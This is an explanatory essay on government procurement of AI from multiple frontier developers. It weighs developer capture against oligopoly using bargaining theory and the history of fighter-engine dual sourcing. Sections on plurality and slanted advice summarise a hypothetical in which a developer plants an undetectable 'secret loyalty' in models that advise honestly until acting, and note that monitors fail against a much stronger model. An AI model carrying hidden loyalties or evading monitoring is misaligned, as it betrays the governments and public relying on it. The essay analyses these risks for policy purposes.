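# Does Buying AI from Several Developers Protect Governments from Capture, or Create an Oligopoly?

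## What does it mean for an AI developer to capture a government, and what is a government buying when it buys from several?

Government agencies in many countries now do part of their work with large AI models, which they rent from the companies that train them. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable models, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Renting from them revives an old worry about contractors, that a firm the state cannot do without may come to influence what the state does. The usual remedy is vendor plurality, the use of several AI suppliers instead of one, but people disagree about whether it works.

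Rulemaking is one place where the worry has become concrete. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft federal regulations with Google's Gemini model. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than a hundred staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and the department's general counsel later said that a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes. Outsiders will struggle to tell which rules began this way. The law scholar Bridget Dooling points out in an abstract, published in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), that agencies do not acknowledge AI use in particular rules and that AI-written text can pass undetected.

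Military planning is another. Goodwin and Salem (2026) note in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* that Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, has built Anthropic's model Claude into platforms that the US uses in operations involving Iran. For benefit claims, the US budget office already has a category, "high-impact AI", for systems whose output is the main basis for decisions on matters such as a person's access to housing, insurance or a public programme. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Vought (2025) tells agencies to work out before they buy a system whether it is likely to be high-impact.

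### Four kinds of power

Developer capture is a condition in which an AI developer can bend government decisions to its own interest because the government depends on it. It differs from regulatory capture, in which rules or enforcement come to serve the regulated firms instead of the public, because a firm can achieve that through lobbying alone, even if nobody in government relies on its product. A large contract is not enough to count as developer capture either. Späth and Molinero Junior (2025), in *Infrastructural Capture*, distinguish privatisation, in which state functions move into private hands, from state capture, in which the power to decide moves there. They think privatisation can lead to state capture through a loop. Agencies outsource hard tasks to better-equipped firms and become dependent on them, which gives the firms political influence that they use to win the next round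 of outsourcing.

A supplier's leverage is what it can extract by threatening to withdraw, degrade or reprice its service. Leverage and influence together give a developer four kinds of power. They are worth distinguishing because a second supplier might remedy one without affecting another.

In the simplest form of capture, a developer can raise its prices because the agency cannot leave. This wastes public money, but it need not change any decision apart from the budget.

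Developers also have the power to refuse or restrict uses, either through their terms of service or by training the model to decline certain requests. Anthropic's refusal to drop two such limits, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, led to its break with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War). *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes a less visible version, in which the supplier updates the model and the new version answers differently or refuses work the old one did. Whether refusal amounts to capture is debatable, since any seller may decline a sale and many people would welcome a firm's refusal to support mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On the definition above, it is capture if the government gives way because it has no other means of doing the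 task and the firm refuses out of self-interest. The first condition is much easier to check than the second.

The third power works through advice. A developer shapes its model, and the model shapes what officials see when it summarises evidence, ranks options or drafts a rule. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a framework for governments choosing between renting a model and building one, treats this as agenda-setting power: a state that relies on someone else's model may give up control over how it handles sensitive subjects such as history or national identity. This can happen without anyone at the developer intending it. Wei and Shu describe officials who slowly fit their expectations to what the dominant model does well, and who cannot work out why it left something out because only the supplier can see inside it. *AI in Government* also describes a darker scenario, taken from an essay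 on AI-enabled coups, in which someone plants an undetectable "secret loyalty" in a model. That scenario is hypothetical and deserves less weight than gradual, unintended influence.

Finally, a developer can influence the law through politics. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating its own draft AI bill in Congress. According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and Anthropic had spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The company called the proposals sensible policies that it had advocated since June. Proposing a bill is not capture, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*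 (2025) observes that even a process that ends in capture need not be corrupt. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that lawmakers who know they do not understand a technology ask those who do, mostly the dominant companies. A developer could gain influence this way even if the government bought nothing from it, but buying adds to that influence, since officials may hesitate to regulate a firm strictly when their own offices depend on its product.

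### Switching cost and lock-in

A supplier's leverage depends mainly on switching cost, which is the money, time and lost performance involved in changing supplier. Suppose a ministry pays a developer called Arden £10 million a year to help settle disability claims, and a rival, Brook, offers an equally good service for £8 million. To switch, the ministry would have to rewrite its instructions, reconnect its case files, test the new model's accuracy and retrain staff, at a cost of £9 million. Switching would save only £6 million in fees over a three-year contract, so the ministry stays. This is called lock-in, where the switching cost is so high that a buyer stays with a supplier it would otherwise leave. Arden could raise its price to £11 million a year before the ministry would break even by switching.

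Scholars disagree about how high these costs are for AI. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), a study of business software, argues that they are fairly low for firms that write their own software with AI, because several providers offer comparable models and the code stays portable. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) warns that an organisation can now come to depend on one company's models to produce its software, as well as on one platform for its systems and one provider for its infrastructure. An agency that depended on one company's models in this way would own its code but struggle to maintain it without the model that wrote it. Both arguments seem partly right, since a department may be able to switch models in an afternoon but would need much longer to change everything it has built around the model's answers.

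A recent American case shows how hard it is to tell lock-in from convenience. In October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it would give Anthropic a contract without competition, on the ground that only Claude could meet its needs. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* lists chat, drafting and summarising among those needs, and any frontier developer sells these. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, read the notice as an apparent admission of dependence. But HHS had switched Claude off earlier in the year, under a government-wide ban, and had managed without it. The contracts lawyer David Timm, in FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*, presumes that it used other models. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS,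 had begun moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini. The department describes the new award as a six-month bridge to a longer-term contract, for which it plans a competition with several winners. HHS could evidently switch developers, but officials preferred not to do so again.

### Three things "several vendors" can mean

Suppose now that the ministry has contracts with three developers, Arden, Brook and Crane. It settles 40,000 disability claims a month, answers letters from the public and drafts regulations. The way it divides this work among the developers determines what it has bought, and the difference would become clear if Arden withdrew.

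One possibility is that a ministry approves several developers but uses only one. All three developers have passed the security review and any office may order from any of them, but every office has ordered from Arden. When Arden leaves, the ministry can order from Brook the same morning, which usefully spares it a tender. But claims still have to wait, because nobody has tested Brook's model on disability claims, the case software fits Arden's, and the staff have learned to catch Arden's mistakes and not Brook's. HHS was in roughly this position when it wrote its notice, though it had already shown that it could leave.

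Under overlapping supply, two or more suppliers can do the same task, so one can replace another. Suppose Arden handles 20,000 of the ministry's 40,000 monthly claims, Brook 12,000 and Crane 8,000, and the contracts let the ministry double any firm's volume at short notice. If Arden leaves, Brook goes to 24,000 and Crane to 16,000, and all the claims go through. Even when no supplier leaves, the ministry has to test and maintain three systems and explain why two claimants with the same facts may get different treatment from different models. If the contracts had no clause about extra volume, or if Brook and Crane had no spare computing power, half the claims would still stop when Arden left.

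Under divided supply, each supplier handles a different task and none can replace another. Arden settles claims, Brook answers letters and Crane drafts regulations. The ministry doesn't depend on any one vendor for all its work, but if Arden leaves, every disability claim stops, because Brook and Crane have never handled one. Letters and regulations would continue, so dividing the work limits the damage from one firm's withdrawal, but it also makes some damage more likely. If each firm has a 5 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one task stops is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. With one supplier for everything, the chance would be 5 per cent, but all three tasks would stop.

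A government that signs several contracts may be buying a right to order, a working replacement, or simply a wider range of services. Wei and Shu propose asking whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws, or fails certification. Of the three arrangements, only overlapping supply passes this test, and only with spare capacity. Most countries face a further risk because the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and almost every other state reaches the best models through interfaces and cloud services. If Arden, Brook and Crane are all American and the ministry is not, one export order from Washington could cut off all three at once.

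### Two rival claims

The argument for buying from several developers is that competition removes any single firm's hold, so the government need not care whether its suppliers are well-meaning. Arden's threat to leave is frightening only if leaving would hurt the ministry more than it hurts Arden. Once Brook can take over the claims within a week, leaving would mostly hurt Arden's own revenue, and the same goes for raising its price or adding a new restriction on use. Vought's guidance tells agencies that competition gets them better AI at lower cost, and warns them against "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump blamed earlier administrations for such dependencies and gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so that they could quickly take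 on advanced models from multiple vendors. The memorandum also requires contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter a system on which American forces depend.

Critics reply that this trades one powerful firm for a small group of them. Frontier models cost so much to train that economies of scale favour a few providers. When sellers are so few that each takes the others' behaviour into account, the market is an oligopoly. Its members compete for contracts, but all of them gain if governments spend more on AI or if the law makes developers less liable for harm. A ministry can credibly threaten to replace Arden with Brook, but not to replace Arden, Brook and Crane together. Späth and Molinero Junior fear a state whose conduct depends on the calculations of "a handful of corporations", and Tech Policy Press' *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks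 to Public Procurement* makes a similar complaint about the one-dollar deals that brought Anthropic and OpenAI into US agencies together. There is a partial precedent in Britain, which set out over a decade ago to end its reliance on a "tiny oligopoly" of IT contractors. Horton (2025), in *A Decade After Breaking Up Big IT*, reports one industry executive's view that the reforms achieved their main aim, but that the public sector now depends on large cloud companies instead.

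The two claims are partly compatible because they are strongest about different powers. Competition most directly limits a developer's power over prices and refusals, since a rival can gain the business it loses. The concern that developers will act as a group is most plausible in law and politics, where rivals can want the same thing. Influence through a model's advice is harder to classify. Officials who compare models with different slants might be able to correct for them, but comparison wouldn't help if the models all had the same slant.

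### How big is the market?

The best public count of US federal AI contracts is in Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, which covers contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion, up 966 per cent from $675 million in the 2024 edition. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, a June follow-up by the same researchers (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), gives $355 million for 2024, which does not fit their own percentage. The contracts' potential value, which is what they would be worth if agencies used them in full, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion, and the number of contracts rose from 961 to 1,743. These are totals over the period, not yearly spending. For scale, Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractor Giants Dominate, Tier of Small Firms Shrinks* (2026) puts the whole federal procurement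 market at $810 billion.

Federal AI buying is concentrated in the Pentagon, which accounts for 1,319 of the contracts and 98.9 per cent of the potential value. Only 28 of 441 federal agencies have any AI contract at all. Most of the value goes to a few large firms, although 87 per cent of vendors hold just one or two contracts. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, names these firms as Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC.

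None of those five is a frontier developer. They are mostly integrators, which assemble systems for the government out of other companies' parts, so the figures describe competition to build systems rather than to supply the models. Goodwin and Salem observe that Palantir's platforms use Claude, which is also available in Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Bedrock. An agency could therefore sign with three vendors and get the same model from each. Spending is also a poor guide to dependence because an agency can rely on a model that is priced very low. HHS gave its whole workforce Claude in December 2025, after Anthropic had offered it to agencies for a dollar a year.

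## In theory, when does a second supplier weaken the first?

A second supplier weakens the first if the government would lose little by switching, and bargaining theory provides a way to calculate how much. Suppose the first supplier, Arden, spends £20 million to provide a service worth £100 million to a ministry. Any price between those figures leaves both sides better off, so they are bargaining over a gain of £80 million. If the ministry has no alternative supplier and both sides are equally keen to settle, they will probably split the gain equally, so each keeps £40 million and the price is £60 million.

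Now suppose that Brook offers a service worth £90 million for £30 million, and that moving to it would cost the ministry £10 million. The ministry would gain 90 − 30 − 10 = £50 million by switching. This is its outside option, the best it can get if the talks with Arden fail. Arden must offer the ministry at least that much, which leaves 80 − 50 = £30 million to bargain over. If they split that equally, the ministry ends up with 50 + 15 = £65 million and pays Arden 100 − 65 = £35 million. Brook's offer saves the ministry £25 million even though Brook sells nothing.

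The saving disappears if switching costs £60 million, because the ministry would then gain 90 − 30 − 60 = 0 by leaving. The two sides would again split 80, and the price would return to £60 million. A weaker rival lowers the price by less. If Brook's service is worth only £60 million, with the same price of 30 and a switching cost of 10, the ministry would gain 60 − 30 − 10 = 20 by leaving. That leaves 60 to split, so the ministry gets 20 + 30 = 50 and pays £50 million. With this method, the price is always 60 minus half the value of the outside option.

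### When a threat to leave is empty

Many economists use this method, but Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, call it naive. They argue that an alternative should matter only if the bargainer would actually take it. Without Brook, the ministry gets 40 from Arden. The weak rival would give it only 20, so the ministry would never switch, and Arden can keep charging 60. The strong rival would give it 50, so the ministry could credibly switch, but Arden only has to match that offer by cutting its price to 50.

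*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) illustrates this "outside option principle" with a house sale. A seller who can already get £60,000 from one buyer gains nothing from another buyer's offer of £59,000. Binmore et al. tested the principle against the conventional method in a laboratory, and the principle predicted the deals better.

| Brook's offer | Ministry's gain from leaving | Price if they split what remains | Price if only a real threat counts |
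|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Worth 90, switching cost 10 | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| Worth 90, switching cost 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Worth 60, switching cost 10 | 20 | 50 | 60 |

The disagreement matters most when the rival is weak. If a rival can lower the price only when the ministry would do better by switching to it, a Brook whose service is worth 60 would not lower Arden's price, even if switching were free, because the ministry would get 30 by leaving and already gets 40.

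Which method suits a government depends on what it can do during the talks. Muthoo distinguishes an outside option, which a bargainer takes by ending the talks, from an inside option, which is what the bargainer receives while they continue. A ministry that has only a signed contract with Brook has an outside option. If Brook already handles some of the claims and can take the rest during the dispute, the ministry also has an inside option, which improves its terms even if it does not intend to leave Arden. Suppose Brook can run the whole service during the talks and the ministry has already paid the £10 million to connect it. The ministry then gains £90 million − £30 million = £60 million while it waits, the two sides split the remaining £20 million, and Arden's price falls to £30 million.

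Patience works similarly, since the side that can wait longer gets the better deal. Muthoo's example is Margaret Thatcher's government, which had the Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before confronting the miners' union. A ministry cannot stockpile decisions on disability claims, and Arden has other customers, so without a working alternative the ministry will usually be less able to wait.

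The same sums apply to terms other than price. Suppose Arden adds a restriction on use halfway through the contract. A ministry with no alternative, paying £60 million and gaining £40 million, would accept a restriction that cost it up to £40 million before giving up the service. A ministry that pays £35 million gains £65 million, but if it could gain £50 million by moving to Brook, it would accept a restriction that cost it no more than £15 million. Arden's threat to withdraw must also be believable, and a firm that cares only about money will seldom leave a profitable contract. Muthoo points out that public commitments change this, because a bargainer who would lose a lot by backing down can hold out for more. If both sides make conflicting commitments, they may reach no deal. A second supplier reduces what the ministry loses if Arden leaves, but it does not make Arden less willing to leave.

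### Why dividing the work can cost more

All of this assumes that Brook can do Arden's job. Under divided supply, Brook cannot, and the ministry may then pay more than it would to a single monopolist. The French mathematician Augustin Cournot worked this out in 1838 using the example of copper and zinc, the metals in brass. *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot* (Salinger, 2008) explains that two monopolists who each sell one of the metals will together charge more than one monopolist who sells both.

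Suppose every disability claim needs two models, one to read the medical evidence and another to decide the award. The ministry sends through a share 1 − P of possible claims, where P is the total price of handling a claim, and supplying the service costs the firms nothing. If Arden supplies both models, it earns P(1 − P), which is largest when P is 1/2. Half the possible claims then go through, and Arden earns 1/4.

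Now suppose Arden performs one step at price a and Brook performs the other at price b. Arden earns a(1 − a − b), which is largest when a = (1 − b)/2. Brook's best price is likewise b = (1 − a)/2. Both equations hold only when each firm charges 1/3, so the total price is 2/3. Only a third of the claims go through, and the two firms together earn 2/9, which is less than the 1/4 that Arden earned alone. Only Brook, which had earned nothing before, is better off. When Arden raises its price, the ministry also sends fewer claims to Brook, but Arden does not bear that loss as a single owner of both steps would.

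When n firms are all essential, each charges 1/(n + 1) and the total price is n/(n + 1), so the total is 3/4 with three firms and 10/11 with ten. *On Cournot's theory of oligopoly with perfect complements* (Amir and Gama, 2025) proves that this pattern does not depend on the simple demand curve used here. Under quite general assumptions, each additional essential seller raises the total price and lowers both the buyers' benefit and the sellers' combined profit. The paper mentions boats on the Seine around 1400, which passed so many toll stations that shipping often cost more than the cargo. A government faces the same structure when one company supplies the model, another the cloud it runs on and a third the software around it, and none of them has a substitute.

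Any one essential firm can also stop the whole service. Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, analyse this as an "anticommons", in which several owners each have the right to exclude others from a resource, so people use it too little. If claims need all three firms from the earlier example, there is a 14 per cent chance each year that at least one firm withdraws and every claim stops. The order of signing also matters. Amir and Gama describe landowners along the route of a public project, where the last to sell can hold out for more because the government has already bought the other plots.

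A serious objection to Cournot's result is that he assumed sellers post prices that buyers can only accept or reject, whereas large government contracts are usually negotiated. In Spulber's model (*Complementary Monopolies and Bargaining*, 2016, partly funded by the chipmaker Qualcomm), each supplier offers a maximum quantity and then bargains over price. The suppliers then sell as much as a single monopolist would, at a lower total price than that monopolist would post.

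This removes the lost sales but does not protect the buyer's share. Under Spulber's formula, a buyer who needs n suppliers gets 1/(n + 1) of the gain when all parties have equal bargaining power. In the £100 million example, a ministry that bargains with one supplier keeps £40 million and pays £60 million. If it must bargain with two essential suppliers, each with half the cost, the £80 million gain is split three ways, so the ministry keeps £26.7 million and pays £73.3 million. Dividing the work still costs the ministry money, though for a different reason from Cournot's.

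Both results hold only if the tasks are useless without one another. Settling claims, answering letters and drafting regulations are mostly separate jobs. A ministry that buys them from separate firms has a monopolist for each, but there is no reason to expect a higher total price.

### What splitting an order costs

Overlapping supply avoids the problem because Arden and Brook compete for the same work. Its costs are best known from weapons purchasing, where governments have long used dual sourcing. They buy the same thing from two suppliers at once, often by dividing each year's order (a split award). Two half-sized factories usually make missiles at a higher cost than one full-sized factory, since both need tooling and each gets half the practice. Anton and Yao (1987), in *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve*, model a government that has the developer build the early units and then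 lets another firm bid against it for the rest. By then the developer's unit cost has fallen with experience, so the newcomer starts at a cost disadvantage.

In *Second Sourcing*, Riordan and Sappington (1989) modelled defence procurement in several stages. They found that a second source was often of limited value, and that in many cases expected welfare was strictly lower than with a single source. A firm that expects to share production later also has less reason to invest at the start.

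This pessimism applies less to AI than to missiles. Frontier developers spread the cost of training over customers around the world, so halving one ministry's order should hardly raise their cost per claim. Most of the duplicated learning happens inside the ministry, which has to get to know two models instead of one. The argument about investment applies most to models that a developer builds specially for government, because no other customers help pay for the work.

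Bidders may also prefer to share an order. Suppose that Arden and Brook could each do the whole year's work for £60 million or half of it for £25 million, perhaps because the whole order would strain their computing capacity. If the ministry gives everything to the lowest bidder, competition drives the price down to about £60 million. If it also accepts bids for halves, each firm can ask £70 million for the whole and £35 million for a half, and the ministry splits the order for a total of £70 million. Neither firm gains by undercutting, because winning the whole order at just under £70 million would earn it just under £10 million after costs, and its half already earns it £10 million. The ministry therefore pays £10 million more than it would with a single winner, even though splitting the work reduces the total cost of doing it by £10 million. Lower bids, down to a total of £50 million,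 would also be stable, but the auction doesn't force the firms to make them.

Anton and Yao (1989), in *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation*, found that when a buyer can split a contract between two suppliers who know each other's costs, the auction can lead to collusive bidding even though production is efficient. They add that a buyer may still want the split because it can encourage suppliers to invest before the auction. The firms can collude without talking to each other. Anton and Yao (1992), in *Coordination in split award auctions*, observe that because the total price of a split is the sum of the two bids, either firm can veto it by asking a very high price for its half. This pushes both firms towards a common price that does not vary with their private costs.

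Allowing a split order can also help the buyer. *Split-Award Procurement Auctions with Uncertain Scale Economies* (Anton, Brusco and Lopomo, 2009) models bidders who know only their own costs, where production may be cheaper with either one supplier or two. A common complaint is that suppliers "bid to lose", asking a high price for the whole order to steer the buyer towards a split. High-cost firms do this in the model, but the order is split only when that is the cheapest way to produce. The buyer then pays less than in a winner-take-all auction, but pays more when one firm wins everything. Allowing splits therefore benefits the buyer if a split is likely enough to be efficient, and in that case suppliers' profits rise too.

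A second firm also gives the government information about costs. The procurement theorists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole treat dual sourcing as a matter of contract design. A government cannot see a firm's true costs or how hard it works to reduce them, so it has to leave an efficient firm some extra profit. Another supplier can shrink that profit, though the government may have to pay some fixed costs twice. Anton and his co-authors note that work in this tradition assumes a buyer with more power to commit itself in advance, which a ministry on annual budgets may not have. In *Managing Supplier Switching*, Demski, Sappington and Spiller (1987) assume that two suppliers' costs move together, so one firm's costs are evidence about the other's. They find that it can even be best to replace the incumbent with a firm known to be more expensive, presumably because the risk of replacement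 discourages incumbents from exaggerating their costs.

Dick (1992), in *An Efficiency Explanation for Why Firms Second-Source*, finds that second-sourcing also makes shortages less likely and often lowers the price, and that data from the semiconductor industry are consistent with this explanation.

The bargaining example gives a rough value for keeping Brook on standby. Suppose a standby fee cut the switching cost from £60 million to £10 million. Arden's price would then fall from £60 million to £35 million on the equal-split method, or to £50 million if only a credible threat to switch affects the price. The ministry could therefore pay Brook up to £25 million in the first case or £10 million in the second and break even, before counting any protection against Arden's withdrawal. These figures assume that Brook's price stays at £30 million. The saving would be smaller if the two firms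 kept prices up through tacit collusion, each expecting the other to retaliate against a price cut.

### Plurality as a political check

Price aside, another argument for using several vendors is that no developer should control enough of the state's AI to act against the state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes this case for AI that surpasses top human experts at things like weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Such AI would be far more capable than the systems that existed when the report appeared. The report warns that the head of an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and that a whole workforce of AI systems could then descend from a few compromised ones. If a government bought only from that company, every system it ran, including its weapons, would have the same hidden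 loyalty.

They recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. For autonomous weapons, they propose a "balance of production", with enough manufacturers that no single one could bring about a coup by subverting its own products. They add that the manufacturers must not all rely on one developer's models. Rival developers' systems could also monitor each other in high-stakes settings, but only if their capabilities are similar, because other developers' models can't reliably check the work of one that is far ahead.

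Forethought also recommends contracts that let developers veto especially dangerous uses, and models that refuse to help with a coup, because a head of state is as likely a plotter as a chief executive. A second supplier weakens these safeguards, because a president whose order one developer refuses can take it to another. This is the same outside option that protected the ministry from Arden. Forethought proposes that governments require such safeguards of AI developers through procurement terms, regulation and legislation. If every developer complied, changing supplier would not help a plotter, but the developers would hold a joint veto. Most people would welcome a joint veto on coups, but they might not welcome one on a lawful policy that the developers disliked.

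So buying from several developers can only be one safeguard among several. Forethought presents it that way, alongside audits for hidden loyalties, off-switches for weapons and a limit on how many weapons one person may command. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a later list of one author's priorities, does not include buying from several developers. Its nearest proposal is that any government-led AI project should have "access guarantees so one company doesn't end up controlling the stack". The list focuses on legal limits, logging and oversight by legislatures and courts.

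### When a second model exposes slanted advice

Slanted advice is less dangerous than a coup but more likely. Officials can check for it by giving two models the same question and evidence, which is possible when supply overlaps but not when it is divided. Suppose that Arden's and Brook's models each slant one briefing in ten. If the slants are independent, Brook's model will slant only one in ten of the briefings that Arden's slants, so comparing the two will expose the other nine. If Brook's model instead slants eight in ten of those briefings, and in the same direction, comparison will expose only two.

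Whether a second model provides an independent check depends on the subject. If Arden's model favours Arden's own products, Brook's model is unlikely to share that bias, so comparing their answers should reveal it. But if the ministry is drafting rules on developers' liability for harm, both companies gain from lenient rules. If both models favour leniency, their agreement will look like independent confirmation. Agreement is also misleading when both models have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

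When the models disagree, officials still have to find out which one to believe. In the independent case the models differ on 18 briefings in every hundred, and Brook's model is the slanted one in half of those. Small omissions are harder to catch because two competent summaries of the same evidence always differ a little, so a slant may show only across hundreds of summaries. A secret loyalty of the kind Forethought describes could go entirely undetected if the model gave honest advice until it acted.

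### The four conditions

In theory, a second supplier weakens the first only if it is independent, comparable in quality, ready to take over and inexpensive to switch to. These conditions are demanding. In the £100 million example, Brook charges £30 million and switching costs £10 million. Brook's service must then be worth more than £40 million to affect Arden's price if the government and Arden split what remains, and more than £80 million if only a credible threat to switch counts. Rival models may meet that standard for drafting letters but not for deciding claims.

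Brook also has to be able to start quickly and at full volume. If it needed three months to prepare for a one-year contract, the ministry would get only three-quarters of the £60 million that Brook offers before switching costs. That is £45 million, or £35 million after switching costs, which is less than the £40 million the ministry gets from Arden with no rival. A three-month delay could therefore prevent an otherwise strong rival from affecting the price.

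With the strong rival, the ministry's threat to leave is credible only while the switching cost stays below £20 million. That cost tends to grow as staff and software adapt to Arden, so a ministry that could leave in the first year may be unable to when the contract comes up for renewal. Switching cost matters much less for checking advice, because officials can consult Brook's model without leaving Arden.

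Arden and Brook are independent if whatever makes Arden withdraw, raise its price or slant its advice does not have the same effect on Brook. If there is an even chance that Brook would withdraw at the same time as Arden, the ministry's expected gain from having Brook as an alternative falls from 50 to 25, and its threat to leave Arden is again not credible. A ministry can pay for testing, standby capacity and portable software, but a contract with another American developer would still not protect it against an American export order.

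## Did buying from two suppliers keep defence contractors in check?

The American armed forces were dividing orders between rival firms long before any government bought AI, and often enough to leave a record of prices, failures and political fights. Unlike AI models, weapons often have the Pentagon as their main customer, and sometimes their only one, which affects how far the lessons apply to AI.

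### The engine war of the 1980s

In the early 1980s Pratt & Whitney was the only maker of engines for the F-15 and F-16, the US Air Force's two front-line fighters. Critics complained that costs were rising and that the company was slow to respond to the government's concerns, according to *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan, 2007), testimony to Congress from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The F-16 has only one engine, so safety made these complaints more pressing. The Air Force paid General Electric (GE) to develop an alternative, supported an improved version of Pratt's engine, and from 1983 made the two firms compete every year for shares of the next order.

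The first split, for fiscal year 1985, cost more than giving the whole order to either firm. According to GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition*, the two offers were comparable for the whole order, but GE's was better for a split order, mainly because of its more favourable warranty terms. The Air Force accepted the higher price in return for savings in later rounds, more responsive contractors and more capacity to expand production in wartime. It gave GE the F-16 and Pratt the F-15, which amounted to divided supply for that year. But both firms had to bid again the next year, and their shares changed a lot. The figures up to 1988 come from the Los Angeles Times' *Pratt & Whitney No. 1 in Air Force Engine Orders*, and the 1990 figures from the same paper's *GE Beaten for Biggest Share of Jet Engine Business*.

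| Fiscal year | General Electric | Pratt & Whitney |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 75% | 25% |
| 1986 | 54% | 46% |
| 1987 | 56% | 44% |
| 1988 | smaller share | larger share |
| 1990 | 40% (93 engines) | 60% (138 engines) |

The Los Angeles Times' *GE Still Top Engine Builder for Air Force* reported that GE had won orders for 517 engines and Pratt for 358 by the 1987 round. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* puts the overall split for 1985 to 1990 at 51 to 49. Two firms quietly sharing a market would also end up with about half each, and according to the theory of split awards they have a motive to do so. But the year-to-year swings suggest real competition, since a firm comfortably sharing a market has little reason to let its rival take 75 per cent of it.

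According to Air Force records cited by Sullivan, the first four years of competition saved nearly 30 per cent on buying the engines, about 16 per cent on operating and supporting them, and about 21 per cent over their whole life, measured against the programme's baseline estimate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's 1990 chart *Competition Saves Money and Increases Capability* lists the new engines as having 5 to 15 per cent more thrust than the sole-source engine and twice its reliability and ease of maintenance.

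These figures probably overstate what competition achieved. The Air Force was describing its own programme, and it compared real contracts with an estimate of what the engines would otherwise have cost. After four years, most of the support costs were still to come. Some of the gain may also have come from better technology. Camm and Glennan (1993), in *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, describe the two programmes as an exceptional success, but credit this partly to low technical risk, since both engines were existing designs with small changes to selected parts. Even so, it's hard to believe that competition had no effect, since Pratt had been building these engines for years and its share of the order now depended on their quality and price.

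How the Air Force organised the contest seems to have mattered as much as the number of firms. Sullivan contrasts it with the Navy's F404 engine programme in the 1980s, when the Navy bought the engine from GE and hired Pratt to build extra copies of GE's design. The contractors became somewhat more responsive, but officials told GAO that the arrangement was not ideal because there was no competition between designs. Other engine programmes, which had competition only at the start or only in production, also gained less.

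The Air Force could still make GE and Pratt compete more than 30 years after the engine war began, partly because foreign air forces kept buying F-15s and F-16s, which helped keep Pratt's engine available. When the Air Force planned to buy GE engines for a new version of the F-15 without a competition, Pratt protested in 2020 and the Air Force backed down, Breaking Defense reported. GE still won the competition that followed, with a contract that Defense Daily valued at up to nearly $1.6 billion.

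### The F-35's second engine

Pratt and GE competed again over engines for the F-35, the fighter meant to replace much of the American fleet. Pratt made the main engine, the F135. In 1996 Congress told the Pentagon to develop an alternative, which became the F136, built by GE with Rolls-Royce. The Pentagon funded both engines for a decade, then tried to cancel the F136 in its fiscal 2007 budget. It argued that competition would bring no net savings and that relying on one engine carried little operational risk.

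Sullivan tested the argument about savings in his testimony, estimating that completing, buying and supporting the F135 alone would cost $53.4 billion in 2002 dollars. A second engine would add $3.6 billion if one firm got 70 per cent of the yearly orders and the other 30, or $4.5 billion if they got half each. Finishing the F136's development accounted for $1.4 billion of either sum. Most of the rest arose because each firm would build fewer engines and get less practice, a loss that is greatest with an even split.

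Dividing these sums by $53.4 billion gives a break-even saving of only 7 to 8 per cent. Sullivan's break-even figures were higher, at 10.3 per cent for the 70/30 split and 12.3 per cent for the even one. He discounted the savings because they would arrive over decades while the extra spending came early, and he assumed no savings on development or on the first five production lots. He thought it reasonable to expect competition to break even, given the 21 per cent saving that the Air Force had reported for the F-16's engines. By March 2010 GAO had raised its estimate of the extra investment to between $4.5 billion and $5.7 billion, with a break-even point of 10.1 to 12.6 per cent.

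Defense Secretary Robert Gates answered this in February 2010, telling Congress that almost no customer would buy both engines. He said the Navy and the Marines wanted only one type because space on ships is limited, and European partners would probably choose the engine with a European maker, so only the Air Force's share would be open to competition. If Gates was right, GAO had counted savings on too many engines, because its estimate covered all 2,443 planned American aircraft. Ashton Carter, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said his department had been unable to substantiate the "hypothesized savings", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

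But the Pentagon's own case for cancelling had been weak. GAO's *Tactical Aircraft* (2006) found that the department had decided without a comprehensive analysis, and Sullivan later added that the Pentagon had counted money already spent and left out long-term savings on support. Of the three studies listed by the Congressional Research Service, those by the Pentagon and the Institute for Defense Analyses found that competition would not repay the investment, while GAO's found that it would. All three found non-financial benefits.

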